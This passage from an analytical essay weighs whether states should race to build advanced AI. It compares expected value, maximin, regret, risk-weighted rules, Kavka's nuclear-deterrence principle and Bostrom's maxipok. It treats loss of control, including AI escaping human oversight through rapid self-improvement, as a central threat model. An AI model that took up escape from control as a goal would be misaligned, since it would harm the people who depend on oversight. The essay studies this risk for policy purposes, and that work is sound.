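It makes less difference than those figures suggest, though. The extra risk worth accepting is 39 percentage points when q is 5%, but only 28 points when q is 30%, because there is less to win when the world is already more likely to end badly. As we saw in the previous section, a careless rival also raises p, so raising q alone makes racing look better than it is.

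Some people who favour slowing down also think q is well above zero. Rodriguez and Cox's notes on a podcast episode report that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under "Plan A", a coordinated slowdown in which countries regulate their own companies and verify what the others are doing. One-sided restraint would probably be more dangerous, but even a q of 15% would raise the break-even risk in our example to 50%.

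*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two players in which the chance of ruin at any moment is the same whether a player leads or follows. The expected loss from ruin is therefore the same in both positions and cancels out when a player compares them. In this model, the point at which deploying AGI becomes worthwhile depends on the cost of the investment, the follower's share of the benefits and the chance that the AI turns out safe, but not on how bad a catastrophe would be.

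In our terms, p equals q in this case. Racing is then better whenever it improves the chance of winning and a win is better than domination, however terrible loss of control would be. This result depends on the two risks being exactly equal. If restraint lowers the risk at all, the severity of loss of control matters again. The worse it would be, the closer d gets to 1 and the smaller the reduction in risk needed to justify restraint. At a d of 0.8 in our example, a reduction of 10 points would be enough.

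### When no risk is too high

Some people have no break-even risk. In the simplest case, where restraint makes domination certain, this is true of anyone with a negative d, because racing is never worth less than 0. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that enmity could exceed 1, meaning that a team would prefer a disaster to the other team's triumph, but they leave this case out of their model.

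When restraint still leaves some chance of winning, a slightly negative d isn't enough. Someone with a d of −0.2 in our example has a break-even risk of 80%, because a 30% chance of winning without a race is worth protecting. The break-even risk disappears only when b + (1 − b)d is no longer positive, or when

d ≤ −b / (1 − b).

With b at 0.3, that means a d of about −0.43 or lower. The earlier example, in which a 10% chance of extreme, permanent cruelty brought d down to −0.6, meets this condition. If b were 0.6, d would have to fall to −1.5. People who say they would race at any risk must therefore think domination is so much worse than losing control that it outweighs the chance of winning without a race. Evidence that this chance is high could change their minds even if their view of domination stayed the same.

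At the opposite extreme, suppose racing did not improve the chance of winning, perhaps because it provoked the rival into racing too. The break-even risk would then be no higher than q, and racing would make sense only for someone who thought it *lowered* the risk of losing control.

### Why a figure for p settles nothing on its own

Suppose two ministers both think that racing carries a 20% risk of losing control, and both accept the other figures in our example. The one with a d of 0.3 should race, since 20% is well below the 44% threshold, while the one with a d of 0.8 should hold back, since 20% is above the 15% threshold. They disagree about d, so a debate about alignment research might never reveal why they reach different conclusions. Two other ministers might differ widely on the risk, putting p at 10% and 40%, yet both have good reason to race because they share a d of 0.3 and both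 estimates are below 44%.

Whether racing is worthwhile depends as much on the alternative as on the risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today and compares launching superintelligence with never building it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400 years by curing diseases and ageing. Launching then increases life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

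The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* compares building superintelligence with a pause by both sides. It finds that building stops being worthwhile at a 10% risk of doom if doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and at a 1% risk if doom is 99 times as bad.

Each limit in the table equals 1 minus the value of the alternative, measured on a scale where the catastrophe is 0 and success is 1.

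| Alternative to going ahead | Value of the alternative | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence, if success would add 1,360 years of life | 0.03 | 97% |
| Certain domination, with d at 0.3 | 0.30 | 70% |
| No superintelligence, if success would add 20 years of life | 0.67 | 33% |
| A pause by both sides, if doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good | 0.90 | 10% |
| A pause by both sides, if doom is 99 times as bad | 0.99 | 1% |

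The 97% and the 1% differ because Bostrom compares success with people's deaths from ageing and disease, while the essay compares it with a present that it treats as almost as good as winning. Neither figure is an estimate of danger, so the gap between them doesn't show that the sources disagree about how dangerous AI is.

The effect of d can reverse if the alternative to racing is an agreement by both sides to stop. A higher d has so far counted against racing, because one-sided restraint is more likely than racing to end in domination. Under a mutual agreement, neither side would dominate the other, so d would affect only the value of racing, and a higher d would count in its favor. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which studies how AI chips could help enforce such agreements, treats defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe. It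 acknowledges that this is unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs, and that correcting the assumption could make breaking an agreement more tempting, because losing the resulting race would be less terrible.

Suppose that a joint halt is worth 0.6 to a state with an even chance of winning a race. The state should prefer racing to the halt only if p is below 8% when d is 0.3, or below 33% when d is 0.8. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be bearable therefore has a weaker reason to race rather than hold back alone, but a stronger reason to race rather than join a halt.

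The Institute for Law & AI makes a related point with the example of a footrace. A runner level with an opponent at the start should run as fast as possible if winning and losing are the only options, but cancelling the race looks better if both runners can agree to it. With the joint halt again worth 0.6 and d at 0.3, a state with a 95% chance of winning should prefer racing to the halt up to a risk of 38%, while a state with an even chance should prefer it only up to 8%. A lead makes a joint halt less attractive, even though it makes one-sided restraint safer.

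The break-even risk also applies only to the two options being compared. Bostrom's 97% is the break-even point between launching immediately and never launching, but waiting could be better than either. In many of his models the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

### When estimates of p fall on both sides

Expert estimates of the danger range from a few per cent to near certainty, so for most values of d, some are above the break-even risk and others below it. Someone who is uncertain about p can still use expected value to decide. Because the value of racing falls linearly as p rises, they need only compare their average estimate of p with the break-even risk.

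Someone might think there is a 60% chance that alignment is fairly easy and racing carries a 10% risk, and a 40% chance that it is hard and racing carries a 60% risk. Their average p is then 30%. With q at 5%, they should race if their d is 0.3 and hold back if it is 0.8. Using 10% for p because it is the more likely figure would be wrong, since it ignores the 40% chance that the risk is 60%.

But if alignment is hard, restraint is more dangerous too. If q is 2% in the easy case and 50% in the hard one, the average q is 21%, and the break-even risk for someone with a d of 0.8 rises from 15% to 29%. That is almost the same as their average p, so the choice is now nearly a tie rather than a clear case for restraint.

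Near the break-even point, racing and restraint have almost the same expected value. If d is 0.3 and p is one percentage point above the break-even risk, racing is worse by less than 0.01, on a scale where a controlled win is worth 1. A difference this small gives little reason to choose either policy, and a small change to any input would reverse the result.

A government in that position should look for measures that help whether or not racing is the right policy, such as better protection against theft. A safety test that lowers p from 30% to 25% and a from 80% to 79% would raise the value of racing from 0.60 to 0.64, so even a government determined to race should want it. The government could also write down its break-even risk in advance, along with the evidence that would persuade it that p had passed that level. Otherwise, officials who have invested heavily in a race may keep finding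 reasons to accept a little more risk.

### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

All these results rest on figures that nobody can measure. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on such figures. They see only three ways for a forecaster to justify a probability to a sceptic, and think that all three fail here:

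- Forecasters can count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents. But nothing in history closely resembles losing control of a superintelligence.
- They can calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do when they estimate the risk from large asteroids. There is no comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop.
- They can rely on their own judgement. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, while people with strong records in general forecasting gave 0.38%. An expert near the top of the experts' range and a general forecaster near the bottom of theirs differed by a factor of at least 100, even after months of trying to persuade one another.

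A forecaster can have an excellent track record and still greatly exaggerate rare dangers, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and another who also knows it but never gives an estimate below 1%. Showing reliably that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons why estimates might be too high. Many people become AI researchers because they believe that AI can change the world, and people who already worry about AI may be more inclined to take up forecasting.

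This is a strong case against treating anyone's p as a fact, but a weaker one against comparing racing with restraint. The comparison often doesn't require a precise figure. If a person's break-even risk is 44%, a true p of 0.25% and one of 12% lead to the same choice. Forecasters' skill is also hardest to measure for very rare events. It takes a vast number of forecasts to test whether someone can tell a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk, but far fewer to test whether they can tell 10% from 50%, although success at forecasting elections may still be little evidence of skill at forecasting AI.

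The objection also applies to racing. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But a government that races exposes everyone to danger because of equally controversial beliefs about what China would do with advanced AI and whether the United States would win. There are no better statistics for a, b or d than for p. Any policy is a bet on some view of these quantities, and keeping them vague makes the bet harder to criticise.

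Ranking the outcomes would avoid most of the invented numbers, but it would not settle whether a state should race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum score the possible outcomes of a race and warn that only the order of the scores matters. Because of the dangers they describe, they lower the score for both sides racing from 2 to 1, still above the 0 they give a state that holds back while its rival races. Yet they are unsure whether a state should race even if it is certain that its rival will. They also note that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, which their scores do not fully capture. They would have to estimate how much worse, which is what d measures.

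The formula is most defensible as a way to work out what a person has to believe to support racing. Someone with a d of 0.8 who expects a 60% chance of winning after slowing down, and otherwise accepts our figures, can support racing only if they think p is below 9%. Critics can then ask why they are so confident. The formula cannot supply evidence for that confidence, and anyone who presents 44% as a finding about the world has misunderstood it.

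### Tiny chances of vast losses

A different objection is that expected value lets very unlikely outcomes decide everything if they are bad enough. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) illustrates this by weighing the benefits of a year of scientific progress against the chance that new technology causes extinction. Using forecasts that put the extra risk at about 1 in 625,000 per year, it finds that the risk outweighs the benefits if the long-term future is worth more than about 19,000 to 91,000 years of life at today's population and living standards. With experts' higher estimates of the risk, that threshold falls to about 95 to 472 years. Whether science does more good than harm thus depends on a guess about the value of the long-term future.

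The same thing can happen with a race. If the future is vast and domination would last for only a small part of it, d might be 0.999. In our example, the extra risk worth accepting would be about 0.05 percentage points, or roughly 1 in 2,000. A state would have to let its rival take over the world to avoid an added risk too small for anyone to detect. Many people would take this as a sign that the method is flawed.

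One reply is that the probabilities in this debate are not tiny. Many researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, 10% or more, and people routinely insure against much less likely disasters. This is true of the overall risk, but the reply is weaker when d is close to 1, because the decision then depends on a very small difference between p and q.

A better reply is that the stakes are vast on both sides. A reader of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that winning could be as good as doom is bad, or better, since the winner might shape the use of resources far beyond the Earth. If domination would forfeit most of that, d would be close to 0 instead of 1. Small chances of extreme suffering can also raise or lower d. The earlier table of possible futures had a d of 0.44, which gives a break-even risk of 35% with our figures. Adding a 1 in 10,000 chance that the rival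 creates a future worth −1,000,000 lowers d to about −0.67, and no risk of losing control is then too high to justify racing. If an AI outside human control also had the same chance of creating such a future, d would rise to 0.21 and the break-even risk to about 50%.

Nobody can tell these tiny probabilities apart from zero, or from each other, so a recommendation that depends on them is not worth much. A sensible check is to do the calculation with and without the most extreme outcomes. If the recommendation stays the same, the objection doesn't affect it. If it changes, expected value has not settled the choice, and a government needs another reason for its decision.

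## Maximin, regret and other rules for choosing between two catastrophes

Calculating expected value requires a probability for every outcome, and nobody has reliable probabilities for an AI race. Decision theorists have proposed other rules that use no probabilities, or only rough comparisons between them. These rules often conflict, so two governments with the same information and the same fears can reach opposite decisions by following different rules.

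### Three worlds and two policies

A government cannot choose how hard AI is to control, and it may not find out in time. In a forgiving world, developers can keep control of advanced AI even if they build it quickly. In a demanding world, they can control it only if they build it slowly. In a hopeless world, nobody can control it, however slowly it is built.

To keep the comparison simple, suppose that a state always finishes first if it races, and that its rival builds AI slowly if the state holds back. The domination value d is 0.3.

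| Policy | State 1: forgiving world | State 2: demanding world | State 3: hopeless world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Restraint | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

If the rival hurried instead of being patient, it would lose control in the demanding world. Restraint would then be worth 0 there, and racing would be at least as good as restraint in all three worlds.

### Choosing by the worst outcome

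Under maximin, a government chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Racing and restraint tie under this rule because the hopeless world gives both a worst outcome of 0. If a government could rule that world out, the worst outcome of restraint would rise to 0.3 while that of racing stayed at 0, and maximin would favour restraint.

A procedure from the philosopher John Rawls can break the tie. As Harsanyi (1975) describes it in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, when the worst-off members of two societies are equally badly off, Rawls compares the second-worst-off, then the third, until he finds a difference. In our table, this means setting aside one 0 from each row and comparing the next-worst results, which are 0 for racing and 0.3 for restraint, so restraint ranks higher.

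The answer changes if domination is worse than loss of control. With d at −0.2, the results of restraint become −0.2, −0.2 and 0, and maximin favours racing. Almost any other rule would too, because racing is then at least as good as restraint in every world and better in two.

Maximin depends on which outcome is worst, but not on how much worse it is or how likely. With the hopeless world ruled out, moving d from 0.01 to −0.01 changes the recommendation from restraint to racing, though hardly anyone could say which of those two values matches their own view.

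Maximin has a bigger problem in a more realistic table, where either policy can end in either catastrophe. The catastrophe a government fears most is then the worst possible outcome of both racing and restraint, so maximin cannot rank the two policies unless one of them can rule that catastrophe out.

### Choosing by regret

Minimax regret compares each policy's result with the best result any policy could achieve in the same world. The shortfall is the regret, and the rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

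| Policy | Forgiving world | Demanding world | Hopeless world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Restraint | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

Minimising the largest possible regret favours racing. A government that races in a demanding world loses control of AI, but its only alternative was domination, so its regret is just 0.3. A government that holds back in a forgiving world misses a victory, so its regret is 0.7. In general, the largest regret is d for racing and 1 − d for restraint, so the rule favours racing whenever d is between 0 and 0.5.

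Minimax regret is awkward because adding an option can change the ranking of the others. Suppose the two states could also build AI slowly together, and that this would be worth 0.8 in the forgiving and demanding worlds and 0 in the hopeless one. The joint project would have the smallest maximum regret, 0.2. But racing would now have a regret of 0.8 in the demanding world, while the largest regret from restraint would stay at 0.7. Restraint would therefore rank above racing because of an agreement that the government might never get.

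### Weighing the worlds by their chances

To apply expected value, call the chances of the forgiving and demanding worlds P₁ and P₂. Racing is worth P₁, and restraint is worth 0.3 × (P₁ + P₂). Racing is better when

P₁ / P₂ > 0.3 / 0.7 = 3/7.

A government with a d of 0.3 should race if the forgiving world is more than about 43% as likely as the demanding one. For any d between 0 and 1, the threshold is d / (1 − d).

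The chance of the hopeless world doesn't appear in this condition because both policies are worth 0 there. If the chances of the three worlds are 30%, 60% and 10%, racing is worth 0.30 and restraint 0.27. If the hopeless world's chance rises to 90% and the other two keep the same ratio, the values fall to about 0.033 and 0.030. Racing is still slightly better, but the choice matters much less. Someone who becomes more pessimistic in this way has no new reason to prefer either policy, but does have a new reason to look for another, such as a halt by both sides, which would be worth something even if nobody could control the technology.

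Minimax regret also ignores the hopeless world, because the choice makes no difference there. But under maximin, that world determines whether the rule favours restraint or gives no answer.

Someone with no idea of the chances could apply what decision theorists call the principle of insufficient reason and treat all three worlds as equally likely. Racing would then be worth 0.33 and restraint 0.20, and the choice would switch at a d of 0.5, as with minimax regret. But the result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we split the demanding world into three, according to whether safe development takes one, five or ten extra years, there are five equally likely worlds. Racing is then worth 0.20 and restraint 0.24, assuming that the rival would wait as long as necessary, although we have learned nothing new about AI.

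### When is it reasonable to plan for the worst?

According to Harsanyi, most specialists favoured maximin or something like it from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, then turned to expected utility (expected value with outcomes scored by how much a person values them) when they saw what maximin could lead to. In his best-known example, a person in New York can have a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but must fly to take the Chicago job, and the plane might crash. Maximin requires the person to stay in New York, however safe the flight and however good the job. Harsanyi added that anyone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

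His underlying complaint was that a very unlikely event should not completely determine a decision. In our table without the hopeless world, maximin favours restraint even if the chance that AI is hard to control is only one in a million. A government following maximin would have to accept certain domination to avoid a risk smaller than many that people take every day.

Rawls had used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to work out which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. He agreed that it was usually a bad rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* repeats his own example of a lottery that pays either 0 or n, and another that pays either 1/n or 1. If n is 1,000, maximin favours a ticket worth at most 1 over one that might pay 1,000. Rawls thought maximin made sense only if:

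- there is little or no basis for estimating probabilities;
- the cautious choice secures a minimum that a person can live with, and they care relatively little about doing better;
- the other options could lead to results they could not accept.

He later said that the lack of probabilities mattered much less than the other two conditions. He also denied that people who choose this way must be timid by nature. Someone who loves gambling can still sensibly insure a house, and choosing a society's basic rules is far more serious than insuring a house, because nobody gets to choose again.

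In the lottery example, the cautious ticket becomes sensible if the person needs 1/n to stay alive. Harsanyi's answer to such cases was that a person who values survival that highly would usually choose the cautious ticket by calculating expected utility too. He argued that maximin is reasonable only where it comes close to expected utility, and that maximin is wrong wherever the two differ greatly.

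The same test applies to our table. If a government thinks loss of control is far worse than domination, its d is already high, and expected value will favour restraint in many cases without maximin. Someone who also appeals to maximin may be counting the same fear twice.

### Does the AI choice call for precaution?

Many environmental treaties contain some version of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against serious threats before the science is certain. Critics object that people could invoke it to block even useful activities over fanciful worries. Gardiner (2010), in *Ethics and climate change*, answers this objection by applying the principle only where Rawls's three conditions hold.

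An AI race meets the condition about probabilities fairly well. Gardiner, like many economists, calls a danger a "risk" if people can reliably estimate its probability and an "uncertainty" if they cannot. Expert estimates of the probability of losing control of AI vary so much that the danger looks like an uncertainty. That doesn't justify ignoring it, since people also marry and choose careers without good probabilities. The philosopher Anthony Kenny similarly argued about nuclear war in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985) that a catastrophe only has to be "more or less likely", not certain, for holding back to be rational. Supporters of deterrence relied on the same reasoning, because they expected the mere chance of retaliation to restrain the Soviets. Likewise, someone who wants to race because a rival might dominate the world cannot dismiss loss of control just because it isn't certain.

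Loss of control is also unacceptable to almost everyone, but many people would call permanent domination unacceptable too. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) includes the objection that the strong precautionary principle considers only one kind of worst case, when every policy carries some risk of harm. Requiring the danger to be realistic does not settle which catastrophe should take priority. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that scholars who disagree about much else in this debate agree that precaution is warranted only against a realistic possibility, not "a far-fetched fantasy". After the incidents and expert warnings of 2026, loss of control passes that test. Lasting domination probably does too, though advocates of racing have not explained every step from a lead in AI to world power.

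The condition about caring little for further gains is the hardest to meet. With d at 0.3, most of what a government hopes for lies above the minimum that restraint is meant to secure. Restraint doesn't guarantee even that minimum, because AI might be uncontrollable or the rival might be careless. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that this condition would confine precaution to trivial cases, and that climate policy doesn't meet it because cutting emissions costs so much. Gardiner replies that people may care little about what they give up, even when the expense is large. If delaying growth in luxury goods by two years could avoid catastrophic climate change and give everyone a decent life, the loss might be huge in dollars but still unimportant.

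The AI equivalent would be a short delay by a state with a long lead. Such a delay might give up a little of the benefit of winning and hardly any of the chance of winning. Rawls's conditions fit that policy much better than they fit restraint as our table defines it, which gives up all chance of winning. They would also fit a person with a d of 0.95, who thinks a controlled win would be only slightly better than life under the rival.

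### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak, who raises the objection about single worst cases, offers a compromise between maximin and expected value. People who dislike risk can give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would, without ignoring the better ones. One simple way is to square the probability of the better outcome.

Buchak illustrates this with a choice between law school and music school. Success as a musician is worth 10 and success as a lawyer 1, while failure in either career is worth 0. The chance of success is 10% in music and 99% in law. Expected utility favours music, by 1 to 0.99. If we square the chances, music is worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 and law about 0.98.

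In the three-world table, racing gives a chance P₁ of an outcome worth 1, and restraint gives a chance P₁ + P₂ of an outcome worth 0.3. After squaring, racing is better when

P₁² > 0.3 × (P₁ + P₂)².

This requires the forgiving world to be about 1.2 times as likely as the demanding one, instead of 3/7 as likely. Suppose the chances are 45%, 45% and 10%. Expected value favours racing, by 0.45 to 0.27, but with the extra weight on bad outcomes, restraint is better, by 0.24 to 0.20. Unlike maximin, this rule allows a government to race if it is confident enough that AI will be easy to control.

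Buchak considers a wide range of attitudes to risk reasonable. These attitudes matter most when the possible results are very different and a person chooses only once. Someone who takes the same small gamble hundreds of times can expect good and bad luck to even out, but a state cannot average its result over many AI races.

Buchak argues that when our decisions affect other people and we do not know how much risk they would accept, we should presume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. Buchak applies this to climate policy and future generations, but a government in an AI race also takes risks on behalf of billions of people it has never asked. The principle would therefore support giving bad outcomes considerable extra weight. It would not determine which catastrophe was worse, though, and a government that considered domination worse than loss of control could use it to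 defend racing.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two justifications for rules that focus on bad outcomes. One is a dislike of unknown probabilities, and the other is a wish to give more attention to bad scenarios even when the probabilities are precise. The paper finds the second a better basis for precaution. If that is right, better forecasts of AI risk would not make caution unreasonable.

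### Kavka's choice between two disasters

The philosopher Gregory Kavka developed a decision rule for a very similar problem. In 1980 he published an argument about whether a superpower should keep nuclear weapons to deter its rival. Keeping them risked nuclear war, while giving them up risked domination by the other superpower, which was a less grave disaster but a more likely one.

In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka simplified the problem by ignoring every nuclear power except the United States and the Soviet Union. He compared only two policies, complete unilateral disarmament and "minimum deterrence", and judged them by their consequences for humanity as a whole. He considered minimum deterrence far better than the policies the superpowers actually followed.

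He thought neither expected utility nor maximin could plausibly settle a choice of this kind. Expected utility needs figures for the chance of war and for how much worse war would be than domination, and these would be guesses. Maximin needs only a ranking of the outcomes, but it ignores how likely they are. If disarming removed the danger of nuclear war, maximin would recommend it even if disarming made domination almost certain and the chance of war under deterrence was tiny.

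Kavka's alternative, the disaster avoidance principle, is to choose the option with the lowest chance of any disaster. He meant it for people who can rank the disasters by badness and the options by risk, but cannot attach reliable numbers to either. Suppose, for illustration, that deterrence brings a 4% chance of war and a 1% chance of domination, while disarmament brings a 1% chance of war and a 20% chance of domination. The chance of some disaster is 5% under deterrence and 21% under disarmament, so the principle favours deterrence. Kavka concluded that deterrence was morally permissible, at least when judged by its consequences.

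Adding the two risks together treats war and domination as equally bad, which Kavka did not believe. The principle is therefore reasonable only if both outcomes are disasters of broadly similar size and one option is clearly more likely than the other to end in disaster. In the example above, expected value would also favour deterrence unless domination was less than about a sixth as bad as war. A person with no reliable numbers could be fairly confident that domination was at least that bad without knowing whether it was half or three quarters as bad as war.

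The principle fails when one disaster is far worse than the other. Kenny asked whether anyone could believe that the people of Warsaw, in the worst days of martial law, wanted the West to end their suffering with a nuclear bomb. They were already living under the kind of rule the West feared. Treating that life and nuclear destruction as equally bad would ignore a difference that mattered enormously to them.

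### The replies to Kavka

The philosopher Douglas Lackey defended unilateral nuclear disarmament partly by the method that Kavka had rejected. According to James Sterba, Lackey compared the expected consequences of disarming with those of two other strategies, which Lackey called victory and détente. If rough estimates are good enough for that comparison, we don't need a special rule that treats the two disasters alike, and we can give full weight to the greater harm of nuclear war. But Lackey's conclusion is only as reliable as the estimates, which may be little better than guesses. AI researchers now have the same disagreement about whether estimates of catastrophic risk can guide policy.

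In the journal *Theory and Decision*, Bernard (1982) criticised Kavka's paper in *Deterrence, utility, and rational choice*, and Kavka (1982) replied in *Deterrence and utility again*. Ayres and Sandilya (1986), in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, found that maximising utility by the standard formula can lead to policies that fail to prevent catastrophes even when prevention is fairly cheap. They preferred methods that allow more caution, including one of Bernard's. Their result supports Kavka's doubts about expected utility, but not his replacement for it.

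McMahan recommended disarmament, but his rule for choosing would not justify it in the example above either. The rule was to accept a higher risk of domination in exchange for a lower risk of war, as long as the increase was not significantly greater than the decrease. In the example, disarming lowers the risk of war by 3 percentage points and raises the risk of domination by 19. McMahan admitted that if nuclear war was very unlikely under deterrence, disarming might well raise the risk of domination by significantly more than it lowered the risk of war. But if he was right about the actual risks, Kavka's principle might have favoured disarming as well.

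The two rules conflict only in a narrow range of cases. If disarming cut the risk of war from 10% to 5% and raised the risk of domination from 5% to 11%, the combined risk would rise by one percentage point. Kavka's principle would favour deterrence, and McMahan's would favour disarming. Outside that range, Kavka and McMahan disagreed mostly about what the Soviet Union would do.

### How far the nuclear comparison carries over

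The earlier illustration of an AI race has the structure that Kavka described. The two catastrophes had a combined chance of 32% under racing and 52.5% under restraint. Kavka's principle therefore favours racing, and with the other inputs unchanged it would do so until the risk of losing control in a race passed about 41%. As in the nuclear case, people can rank the disasters more confidently than they can measure them, and a mistake may be impossible to undo.

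Kavka, however, defended only minimum deterrence, which does not require a state to outarm its rival. Even a small arsenal can deter a much better-armed rival if enough of it would survive an attack. Racing to be first in AI looks more like the policies he rejected at the start. The closest AI equivalent of minimum deterrence might be to keep defences strong and stay able to catch up without trying to lead. This would work only if a state that was somewhat behind could still protect itself, which may be impossible if a small lead in AI can quickly become decisive.

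Nuclear weapons are dangerous mainly if someone uses them, and deterrence succeeds when nobody does. A state racing to develop AI, however, intends to build and use the technology that might escape its control, so racing can cause the disaster even if the state carries out its plan as intended.

AI restraint also differs from nuclear disarmament. A superpower that gave up its nuclear weapons would make a nuclear war between the two sides less likely, because at least one side could no longer fight one, but a state that stops developing AI does not prevent its rival from losing control. Third parties matter more with AI. Kavka could reasonably set aside the smaller nuclear arsenals of the time, but several laboratories in more than one country might build dangerous AI. Under some assumptions, it isn't even clear which policy has the lower total risk.

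Lock-in, by contrast, makes Kavka's principle a better fit for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. People could expect Soviet rule to end one day. If AI made a rival's rule permanent, domination would be closer in badness to loss of control, and adding the two risks together would distort the choice less.

In the three-world table, however, the principle leads to an extreme result. Restraint always ends in domination or loss of control there, so racing has the lower chance of disaster if there is any chance that the world is forgiving. A government would have to race even if it were 99% sure of losing control, which is hard to accept for anyone who thinks domination is the lesser disaster. Harsanyi's objection to maximin also applies here, because one very unlikely possibility determines the choice.

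### Which outcomes count as catastrophes?

Kavka's principle of minimising the chance of catastrophe implicitly assigns a value to domination. If loss of control and rival domination both count as catastrophes, the only other outcome is a controlled win, so the policy with the lowest chance of catastrophe is the one with the highest chance of winning. Expected value recommends the same policy when the domination value, d, is 0.

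If only loss of control counts, a controlled win and rival domination are equally acceptable, which amounts to setting d to 1. Someone who says we must above all avoid losing control of AI may not realise that, taken literally, this gives no weight to who wins.

Bostrom proposed "maxipok", a rule that can fall anywhere between these two. Someone following it maximises the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He intended it for people trying to do the most good impartially, so it does not favour one's own country. As Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* explains, existential risks threaten either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. A foreign occupation that ended after thirty years would therefore still be an OK outcome, but permanent rule that closed off most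 of what humanity could have achieved would not.

Suppose that loss of control is always an existential catastrophe, that a controlled win never is, and that domination has a chance t of being one. Bostrom's rule then gives the same advice as expected value with

d = 1 − t.

The table applies this to the earlier illustration.

| What counts as a catastrophe | Equivalent d | Chance under racing | Chance under restraint | Better policy |
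|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control and all domination | 0 | 32% | 52.5% | Racing |
| Loss of control and lasting domination, if t is 50% | 0.5 | 23.5% | 28.8% | Racing |
| Loss of control and lasting domination, if t is 20% | 0.8 | 18.4% | 14.5% | Restraint |
| Loss of control only | 1 | 15% | 5% | Restraint |

With these figures, the choice switches when t is about a third. Two people who follow Bostrom's rule and agree about every other probability can therefore disagree about racing just because one expects a rival's domination to last.

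They can also disagree about what counts as a drastic loss. In the earlier table of possible futures, domination had a 40% chance of being permanent but mild and a 10% chance of being permanent and cruel, while loss of control had a 10% chance of leading to a tolerable future run by AI. If we count both that tolerable future and permanent but mild domination as OK, the chance of an OK outcome is 90% under domination and 10% after loss of control. Assuming a controlled win is always OK, d is (0.9 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1), or 0.89. If we don't count permanent but mild domination as OK, d falls to 0.44, even though the forecasts are the same.

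In Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) object to drawing such a line at all. They imagine a strong world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but lock in authoritarian control, making all future civilisation 5% less valuable. If a future with neither extinction nor authoritarian control is worth 1, the expected value of the future is 0.99 without this government and 0.95 with it. We should still welcome the government if nothing matters except existential risk. Otherwise, accepting it would be worthwhile only if the risk of extinction without it was above 5%.

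They argue that Bostrom's rule relies on an assumption they call Dichotomy, that possible futures cluster at the extremes, with few in between. If that is true, the rule comes close to maximizing expected value, because a d of 0.3 would then mean a 30% chance that the world recovers fully from domination and a 70% chance that it loses almost everything. If domination is more likely to lead to a long but permanently mediocre future, anyone using the rule must class that future as either catastrophic or acceptable, and both labels leave out most of what a government would want to know.

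## Why a bigger prize tends to mean a bigger risk of losing control

The domination value d and the risk p both depend on how powerful AI becomes and how quickly. An AI that could let one state rule all the others may also be the kind that people are most likely to lose control of. The break-even formula leaves out this connection because it treats d and p as separate inputs. So does the model by Roussel and colleagues, which keeps the risk from racing at 15% however large the winner's advantage is.

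### From decisive advantage to loss of control

Katzke and Futerman make this argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. They don't try to show that superintelligence is near, or to estimate the chance of losing control of it. Instead, they accept what supporters of a race believe, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this, and ask what follows. For loss of control, the argument runs:

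1. A rival's victory is catastrophic only if superintelligence gives the rival a decisive advantage.
2. Superintelligence gives a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grow extremely fast.
3. Control is hardest to keep when capabilities grow extremely fast.
4. Therefore, if losing the race would be catastrophic, running it is especially dangerous.

The first step is nearly true by definition. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that if the winner has no decisive advantage, defeat "loses much of its anticipated horror", because the other countries could resist together and might catch up in time.

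The second step follows because an advantage is always relative. The winner's AI has to beat today's armies, every other advanced AI that exists when it is ready, and any coalition using those AIs. If each improvement brought only a modest gain, rivals could build similar systems and keep up. A leader might still pull away slowly, but Katzke and Futerman think this is less likely. Rivals would see their defeat coming and could spy on or attack the project, and slow gains tend to spread across borders. A decisive lead therefore probably requires a sudden jump, which could happen if AI takes over AI research or improves itself.

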